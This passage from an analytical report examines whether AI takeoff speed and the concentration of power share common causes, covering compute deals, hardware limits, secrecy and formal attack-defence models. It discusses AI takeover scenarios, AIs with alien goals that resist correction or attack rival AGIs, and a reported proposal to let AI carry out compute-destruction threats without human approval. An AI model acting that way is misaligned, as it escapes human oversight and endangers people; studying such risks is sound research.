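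Signing the deal spreads chips and algorithms among more developers, and they stay spread out if the deal later collapses. If the deal ends openly and everyone resumes work on the same day, nobody gets a head start. The collapse can then concentrate power only by making takeoff so fast that small differences between projects become decisive, which is a direct effect of speed. A secret defection, however, gives one project a head start that would help it at any speed. The breakdown is then a common cause of fast takeoff and concentrated power, although speed makes the head start more valuable.

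Suppose half of these deals break down, and takeoff is fast after 90% of breakdowns but only 10% of deals that hold. If one power becomes dominant after 60% of breakdowns, usually because of an early defection, and after 20% of deals that hold, the correlation between fast takeoff and a dominant power (phi) is 0.33. If instead most breakdowns start an open race and only 30% end with one dominant power, phi is 0.09. Both figures assume that takeoff speed has no effect on whether one power becomes dominant once it is settled whether the deal holds.

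The first figure is slightly above the 0.30 for the seven takeover stories, but it covers only futures with a deal. If one future in ten has such a deal, and speed and polarity are unrelated in the other nine, the phi across all futures falls to about 0.03, so a deal that rare would explain little of the overall relationship between speed and polarity. This calculation assumes that the average chances of a fast takeoff and of a single winner are the same with and without a deal.

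### Threatening to destroy the chips

Plan A's safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction. Each country puts its data centres where the other can destroy them, and its chips work only while the other keeps sending permission. A country that breaks the deal loses its chips. This works only if the other country notices the violation quickly, is willing to respond, and does so quickly.

Davidson worries most that a government would be unwilling to carry out its threat to destroy a cheat's data centres. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear powers from attacking each other, but here it would discourage a government from punishing a cheat, which would then destroy that government's data centres too. The government would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, which could otherwise rebuild the lost computing power, and by then these might make up most of the economy. Davidson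 tentatively suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval. A third major AI power would complicate matters, because no country could threaten everyone's data centres alone.

Carrying out the threat would slow takeoff by destroying most of the world's compute, but it would also leave the remaining compute less equally shared. Each country could keep some chips in storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal, so the American advantage in compute over China would rise from less than 2:1 to 10:1, though China would keep the algorithms it had learnt during the deal. The safeguard therefore tends to pair slower takeoff with more concentrated power, the reverse of the usual pattern.

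Davidson also fears that China could become dominant if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed any chips. China would have nearly caught up in compute and algorithms, and it has a stronger industrial base. Power could then end up concentrated in a different state, even though the deal was meant to distribute it.

### Limiting hardware instead

The main alternative is to stop building chip factories, stop adding compute, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the limits then broke down, the overhang released would be much smaller. A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion called a version of this "Plan A*" and guessed that strict limits on chip supply could gain 15–30 years in many possible futures.

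This approach has its own risks. More compute lets developers run very large models whose written reasoning people can follow, whereas software progress may favour smaller models that reason in a form people can't read. Secret projects can also obtain better algorithms through leaks more easily than they can obtain chips. Davidson suggests reducing that risk by favouring methods that work well only on large clusters. A low-compute algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects would defeat this approach.

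Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but leans towards limiting hardware first because that is easier to reverse. Governments that changed their minds could build more data centres, but few would willingly destroy those they already had.

The two approaches also affect polarity differently. Plan A slows takeoff and deliberately spreads compute, so it produces the usual pairing of slow takeoff with distributed power while the plan remains in force. A freeze on hardware would also slow takeoff, but it would leave most of the world's chips with the American companies that already own them. Unless governments also redistributed those chips, the freeze would do little to link takeoff speed with polarity.

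## Comparing the candidates on the same cases

Two of the seven takeover stories break the usual pairing of fast takeoffs with one winner and slow takeoffs with several. Flash Economy is fast with several winners, and Kokotajlo's scenario is slow with one. A good explanation should account for the pairing but allow these exceptions. The third column of the table below gives each variable's effect among takeoffs of the same length, so the effect of speed itself appears only in the last row. A positive sign means the variable makes fast takeoffs and single winners occur together.

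| Variable | Takeoff | Powers left, at a given speed | Sign of the product | Exception it helps explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New paradigm, cheap and published | Much faster | More | Negative | Flash Economy |
| New paradigm, kept secret | Much faster | Fewer | Positive | Neither |
| More openness | Slightly faster | More | Negative | Both |
| Larger total supply of chips | Faster | More | Negative | Flash Economy |
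| One project with most of the chips | Slightly faster | Fewer | Weakly positive | Kokotajlo's scenario |
| Single state project | Unclear | Fewer projects | Unclear | Kokotajlo's scenario |
| Uniform, lasting cap on compute | Slower | More | Positive | Neither |
| Large runs for a few licensed companies | Slower | Fewer | Negative | Kokotajlo's scenario |
| Compute deal broken by a secret defector | Much faster | Fewer | Positive | Neither |
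| Speed itself | – | Fewer if takeoff is short | Positive | Neither, unless leads vary |

The new paradigm that Byrnes describes, cheap and published, has the wrong sign. It leaves a single winner only through the effect in the last row. The other clearly positive rows each require something that hasn't happened: one project finding the new paradigm and keeping it secret, governments imposing a strict cap and never lifting it, or a deal being signed and then broken.

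Openness explains both exceptions: Flash Economy has several winners because the breakthrough is shared, and hoarding discoveries helps the leader in Kokotajlo's scenario. But it explains them because it pushes takeoff speed and concentration of power in opposite directions, so it can't explain the other five stories, where the two rise and fall together. Takeoff speed can explain all seven if the size of the leader's lead varies from story to story. Flash Economy fits if the runner-up was only weeks behind in a takeoff that lasted months, and Kokotajlo's scenario fits if the leader's lead was unusually large.

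Exceptions are not strong evidence against a common cause. If a cause is present in half of all futures and raises the chances of a fast takeoff and of a single winner from 20% to 80% each, 32% of futures will still have one without the other, so we would expect about 2.2 exceptions in seven cases.

### Odds from the seven stories

A likelihood comparison compares how probable the observed cases would be under each explanation. Here it covers three simple hypotheses. In the first, a same-sign cause has the strong effects just described. In the second, an opposite-sign cause speeds up takeoff by the same amount but makes a single winner less likely. In the third, speed and polarity are unrelated.

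| Hypothesis | Fast, one | Fast, several | Slow, one | Slow, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sign cause | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| No link | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Opposite-sign cause | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Five stories fit the usual pairing and two don't, so the probabilities are:

- same-sign cause: 0.34⁵ × 0.16² = 0.000116
- no link: 0.25⁷ = 0.000061
- opposite-sign cause: 0.16⁵ × 0.34² = 0.000012

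The cases are about 1.9 times as likely under a same-sign cause as under no link, and about 9.6 times as likely under a same-sign cause as under an opposite-sign cause. The first ratio is very weak evidence. Someone who thought a same-sign cause and no link equally likely would raise their probability of a same-sign cause from 50% to 66%. The second ratio is some evidence against opposite-sign explanations like openness.

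Small changes in the coding also change the result here. Splitting brain-in-a-box into its two versions raises the figure from 1.9 to 2.6. Merging the three similar slow-takeoff stories lowers it to 1.03, which is almost no evidence. Coding Kokotajlo's scenario as fast raises it to 4.0.

*Tales of Takeover in CCF World* describes a possible eighth case, set in the future that Davidson's compute-centric report forecasts. Takeoff is fast, but people hand control of large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants of nearly human ability. If we count AI systems, the outcome is multipolar, and it involves no new paradigm. Adding this case lowers the ratio to 1.2.

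The "no link" hypothesis is also too easy to beat, because it implies that half of all stories should be fast and half should have one winner. Only two of the seven are fast, and only two have one winner. If both hypotheses use those proportions, and the same-sign cause still produces a phi of 0.36, the advantage of the same-sign hypothesis shrinks to 1.3 to 1.

None of this helps us choose between explanations with the same sign. If speed acts directly on concentration, and a single winner emerges from 68% of fast takeoffs and 32% of slow ones, the four probabilities are exactly those of the same-sign cause. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore 1, and collecting more stories of this kind would not change it.

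Even 1.9 to 1 overstates the evidence, because the stories aren't independent. If the seven carry only as much information as three independent ones, the ratio is 1.3 to 1. The stories would also probably have been much the same whether or not speed and polarity are linked in the real world. The closer that is to true, the closer the ratio is to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 33 independent cases in the same proportions.

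### Alien goals

In the classic version of the fast, unipolar story, the AI's goals are also alien, meaning they have little to do with what people want or tried to train into it. Perhaps a common cause should explain the alien goals as well as the speed and the concentration of power.

Paradigm change does well on this, because Byrnes traces both the speed and the alien goals of brain-like AGI to its lack of imitation learning. In *Foom & Doom 1* he adds that such a system would be hard to check because it keeps learning, and might later work out something it didn't understand during a test.

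Greenblatt replies that developers can combine imitation with reinforcement learning in basically any paradigm. He thinks even brain-like algorithms would probably perform better with a lot of imitation added, and he expects developers to add it to get returns earlier. His point is about speed, but it seems to apply to goals as well. If developers train a brain-like system on large amounts of human text, takeoff should be smoother and the system's motives may be less strange. The objection therefore counts against both a sudden takeoff and strange motives, which is some reason to think the two have a common source in the lack of imitation. That lack doesn't directly explain polarity, since it has no obvious effect on the number of competitors except through speed.

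The other candidates offer reasons for *undetected* or *uncorrected* bad goals more than for alien ones:

- Secrecy keeps outsiders from examining the system. Byrnes points out that if nobody knows how the new AI works, there can be no public risk evaluations and little outside alignment research. He doesn't think openness would help, because the sharper takeoff would leave no time for either.
- A shortage of chips forces a choice between speed and safety. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), customers, capability research and safety research all draw on one stock of compute. At full speed, half goes to capability research and 5% to safety, and takeoff lasts 18 months. Moving chips to safety would slow takeoff and lower the risk of misalignment.
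- A state in a race might deploy a system before anyone had checked its goals, though a long lead could give it time to do so.
- Compute rules could also buy time for safety work. On the other hand, they would make algorithms that need few chips more valuable, and so might bring forward the paradigm that Byrnes fears.

Only a new paradigm gives a reason to expect an AI's goals to be alien. That counts in its favour if fast takeoff, a single winner and alien goals do occur together.

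The seven stories give little support to this, since at most one contains the complete bundle. In four of them, the AIs pursue roughly what people trained them to pursue. Those objectives range from fairly close to what humans want, in part 1 of "What failure looks like", to crude output targets, in Flash Economy and Production Web. Brain-in-a-box and Kokotajlo's scenario work with either kind of goal. The only story that requires goals unrelated to the training objective is part 2 of "What failure looks like", where takeoff is slow and there are many AIs.

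The case for worrying about AI's goals also doesn't depend on the other two features. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith sets out an argument for catastrophe from power-seeking AI that puts less emphasis than some earlier writers did on extremely rapid progress, self-improvement or one actor dominating the world. This shows that people can believe one part of the bundle without the rest, though not that the bundle is unlikely.

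Even on generous assumptions, the bundle of a fast takeoff, alien goals and a single winner is far from typical. Suppose that half of all futures have a paradigm change, which raises the chances of a fast takeoff and of alien goals from 20% to 80% each, and that 70% of fast takeoffs and 30% of slow ones have one winner. All three features then occur together in 24% of futures, compared with 12.5% if they were unrelated. Byrnes offers one argument for connecting them, but it has a disputed premise, and most of the bundle's apparent support seems to come from how often people have retold it.

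### Candidates that change each other

So far this report has considered each candidate separately. But a state that takes over AI development would probably also control chips and impose secrecy, so three of the candidates could occur together.

The covariance rule, p(1 − p) × *a* × *b*, can handle this only with more terms. For two causes, X and Y, whose effects simply add up:

covariance = V(X) × a₁b₁ + V(Y) × a₂b₂ + C(X, Y) × (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)

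Here *a* is again a cause's effect on speed and *b* its effect on concentration, with 1 for X and 2 for Y. V is p(1 − p) for each cause, and C is the covariance between the causes. The last term can link speed and polarity even if neither cause affects both. Suppose state projects make a fast takeoff 20 points more likely, secrecy makes a single winner 40 points more likely, and neither has any other effect. Neither cause alone then explains any of the link between speed and polarity. But if half of all futures have a state project, and 80% of those projects are secret compared with 20% of the alternatives, phi is about 0.05.

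That formula still treats each effect as a fixed number, but an effect might depend on how much compute powerful AI needs. A cap on large training runs could be very effective if powerful AI needs a huge cluster and do nothing if it doesn't. Byrnes expects researchers to train the new kind of AI on something like ten high-end chips, which would be almost impossible to track.

Suppose half of all futures have a strict cap. Where AI needs a lot of compute, the cap lowers the chances of a fast takeoff and of a single winner from 80% to 20% each. Where AI needs little, both chances are 50% with or without the cap. If the two kinds of future are equally common, the cap's average effect is −0.3 on each outcome, and the simple rule gives a phi of 0.09, while the true figure is 0.18.

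The missing half remains in the data as a correlation both among futures with a cap and among those without one. Someone who held the cap fixed and found this correlation might easily attribute it to a direct effect of speed, though there is none in this example. The fourth test for a common cause, which measures how much correlation is left once the candidate is fixed, can therefore give a wrong result when candidates interact.

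People's expectations also link the candidates. Benjamin Ross Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* (2016) first considers AI projects that chase only short-term gains, and then adds foresight. He uses "singleton" more narrowly than Bostrom, for one superintelligent agent that controls everything. If even one project believes it can create a singleton by investing enough, the others have to race in self-defence, even if they think that project is mistaken. Secrecy makes this worse, because each project must also worry about rivals it hasn't heard of.

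Expecting a single winner could therefore increase investment and make takeoff faster, and the extra investment might help produce the winner people feared. That expectation would be another common cause of takeoff speed and polarity, though it could make power either more or less concentrated. Hoffman notes that projects might also cooperate to hold back an obvious leader, or share their discoveries.

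### A model with separate speed and distribution

One alternative to looking for a single cause is to draw all the causes and see which of them lead to both outcomes. Martin and Eth did this in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), part of a larger model of AI risk. Their model starts from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which can do almost every economically relevant information-processing task that people do, or quickly learn to. It has four outputs:

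- whether AI improving AI leads to an intelligence explosion
- whether there is a jump in ability around HLMI, apart from self-improvement
- how fast the economy grows once HLMI has matured
- whether many comparably powerful systems share the capabilities, or a few hold them

"Takeoff speed" here means the third of these, a rate of economic growth. This differs from the length of takeoff, though faster growth should usually mean a shorter takeoff.

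Tracing the arrows gives the following picture:

| Input | Growth after HLMI | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy improvements near human level | Faster | More, through jumps and gains from extra hardware |
| Kind of AI | No direct arrow | Depends on jumps, fixed costs, ease of sharing and gains from hardware |
| A jump in ability | No direct arrow | Much more |
| Secrecy | No arrow | More |
| Easy imitation of the leader | No arrow | Less |

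The ease of improving intelligence around the human level is the input that most clearly affects both takeoff speed and the concentration of power. If improvement is easy, growth is faster and developers need fewer breakthroughs, so each breakthrough is a larger step and the last is more likely to produce a jump. A leader that spends its profits on more hardware is also more likely to gain a lot from it. All of these effects fit the usual pairing of fast takeoff with concentrated power.

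Byrnes expects the right algorithm to be easy to improve, or in his terms, to have low recalcitrance. So paradigm change may look like a common cause of fast takeoff and concentrated power partly because it stands in for ease of improvement, which language models could also have. If language models turned out to be surprisingly easy to improve past human level, Martin and Eth's model would predict faster growth and more concentration without any new paradigm.

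In this model, the candidate variable secrecy doesn't speed up growth, but fast growth encourages secrecy, because a project gains more by using its discoveries itself than by selling them. Fast growth also makes it harder for imitators to keep up. Martin and Eth draw no direct arrow from speed to concentration, since everyone could accelerate together, but they conclude that a faster takeoff does tend to concentrate AI, by a "highly uncertain amount".

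An AI that resists correction may also be more willing to eliminate weaker rivals. If so, alien goals would be a cause of unipolarity and not just accompany it.

Martin and Eth also classify four views of takeoff. Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, a jump and concentrated AI. Christiano expects an explosion without a jump, and distributed AI. Hanson expects neither an explosion nor a jump, but he expects the economy to double every few weeks or months and AI to be distributed. A sceptic expects doublings to take years and AI to be distributed. Two of the three fast views therefore expect distributed AI, and only the third, Yudkowsky's, includes a jump. Four views are a tiny sample, but they suggest that a jump is more closely tied to a single winner than rapid growth is.

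The diagram's arrows show which beliefs should influence which others, and Martin and Eth say that it isn't strictly a causal model. They link a jump to concentration by assuming that one leading project makes the jump first. They also leave a Manhattan Project-style effort to another part of the model, so this part omits one of the four candidates.

### When takeoff time cancels out

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that the length of takeoff has no effect on polarity in their basic model.

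They define takeoff as the period from an AGI's creation until it is pursuing its goals freely and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. That can end before superintelligence. An attack permanently disempowers any rival that hasn't completed a defence. The model has four parameters:

- *TT*, takeoff time
- *LT*, the lag between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's
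- *AT*, the time an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack
- *DT*, the time it needs to plan and carry out a defence

It also makes eight assumptions:

1. The first AGI can only attack or do something else, and the second can only defend or do something else.
2. Each attacks or defends as soon as it can.
3. Both know which of them is first.
4. There are only two AGIs.
5. An attack succeeds if and only if the target hasn't completed a defence.
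6. There is one round of actions.
7. Neither knows what the other has chosen.
8. They can't avoid conflict by bargaining.

The attack comes at *TT + AT* and the defence at *LT + TT + DT*. Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels, and there is a single winner when:

AT < LT + DT

The leader therefore wins whenever either defence or the lag takes longer than attack. This covers four of the six possible orders of the three times. In the other two, attack takes longest, and the result depends on the exact values. If the lag averages 60 units of time, attack 6 and defence 3, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag averages 15, attack 30 and defence 3, the probability of a single winner is about 0.3%, given the modest uncertainty that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume. They provisionally think defence will often take longer than attack, because finding one hole in a computer system is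 easier than closing them all, although heavy investment may shift the balance towards defence.

This seems to contradict the direct effect of speed, but the cancellation depends on both AGIs having the same takeoff time. Suppose instead that the second copies some of the first one's methods and gets through takeoff 20% faster. With a lag of 120 days, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the leader wins only if:

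30 < 120 + 3 − 0.2 × TT

The leader wins if its takeoff is shorter than 465 days and loses its chance if takeoff is longer. A slow takeoff gives the follower more time to benefit from following.

The assumption that a completed defence always works matters even more. Bostrom argued that the shape of a takeoff affects polarity. In his example, two projects each need nine months to reach a crossover point and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months earlier. The leader then becomes superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the crossover. In the basic model this advantage is irrelevant, because even a much weaker AGI is perfectly safe once it has finished its defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of takeoff could matter if success depended on relative ability.

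Under one rule they mention, the leader's chance of winning is C₁ᵐ ÷ (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ), where *C₁* and *C₂* are the resources each side spends on the conflict. If *C* stands for ability and *m* is 1, the earlier example of a four-month lead and ten doublings during takeoff gives the leader a 61% chance after a five-year takeoff, 91% after one year and 99.9% after two weeks. This rule restores most of the direct effect of speed. I find it more believable for a long conflict, while the all-or-nothing rule suits a single cyberattack.

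Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also relax the first four assumptions. If the AGIs weigh costs and benefits, the leader usually still attacks and the follower still defends, unless a failed attack would be very costly. An AGI that doesn't know whether it is first has more reason to defend. Extra competitors make a single winner less likely, because the leader must beat every one of them. A leader with an independent 90% chance of beating each rival would have a 39% chance of beating nine. Openness and cheap training could therefore affect polarity independently of speed, by adding competitors.

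Newer work also treats takeoff time and follower lag as separate quantities. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses an illustrative follower lag of six months with a takeoff of 18 months, and repeats its main results with a takeoff of 36 months. In models like these, a candidate can be a common cause only if it changes both the takeoff time and at least one of the lag, the attack time, the defence time or the number of competitors.

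Limiting resources looks at first like such a candidate. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect it to slow AGI research and to make a single winner less likely, which is the combination we need. In their example, attack takes 100 units of time, defence takes 50, and the follower lags the leader by 51. The leader just wins, because the follower's defence is not ready until 101. If scarcity makes attack and defence take 50% longer but leaves the lag unchanged, the leader needs 150 units, the follower's defence is ready after 126, and both survive.

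But they hold the lag at 51. If scarcity also slows research, the follower should take longer to reach the point where the leader began. A 50% longer lag is 76.5, so the follower is ready after 151.5 and the leader wins again. Scarcity slows takeoff in both versions, but it spreads power only if it slows fighting more than it slows catching up.
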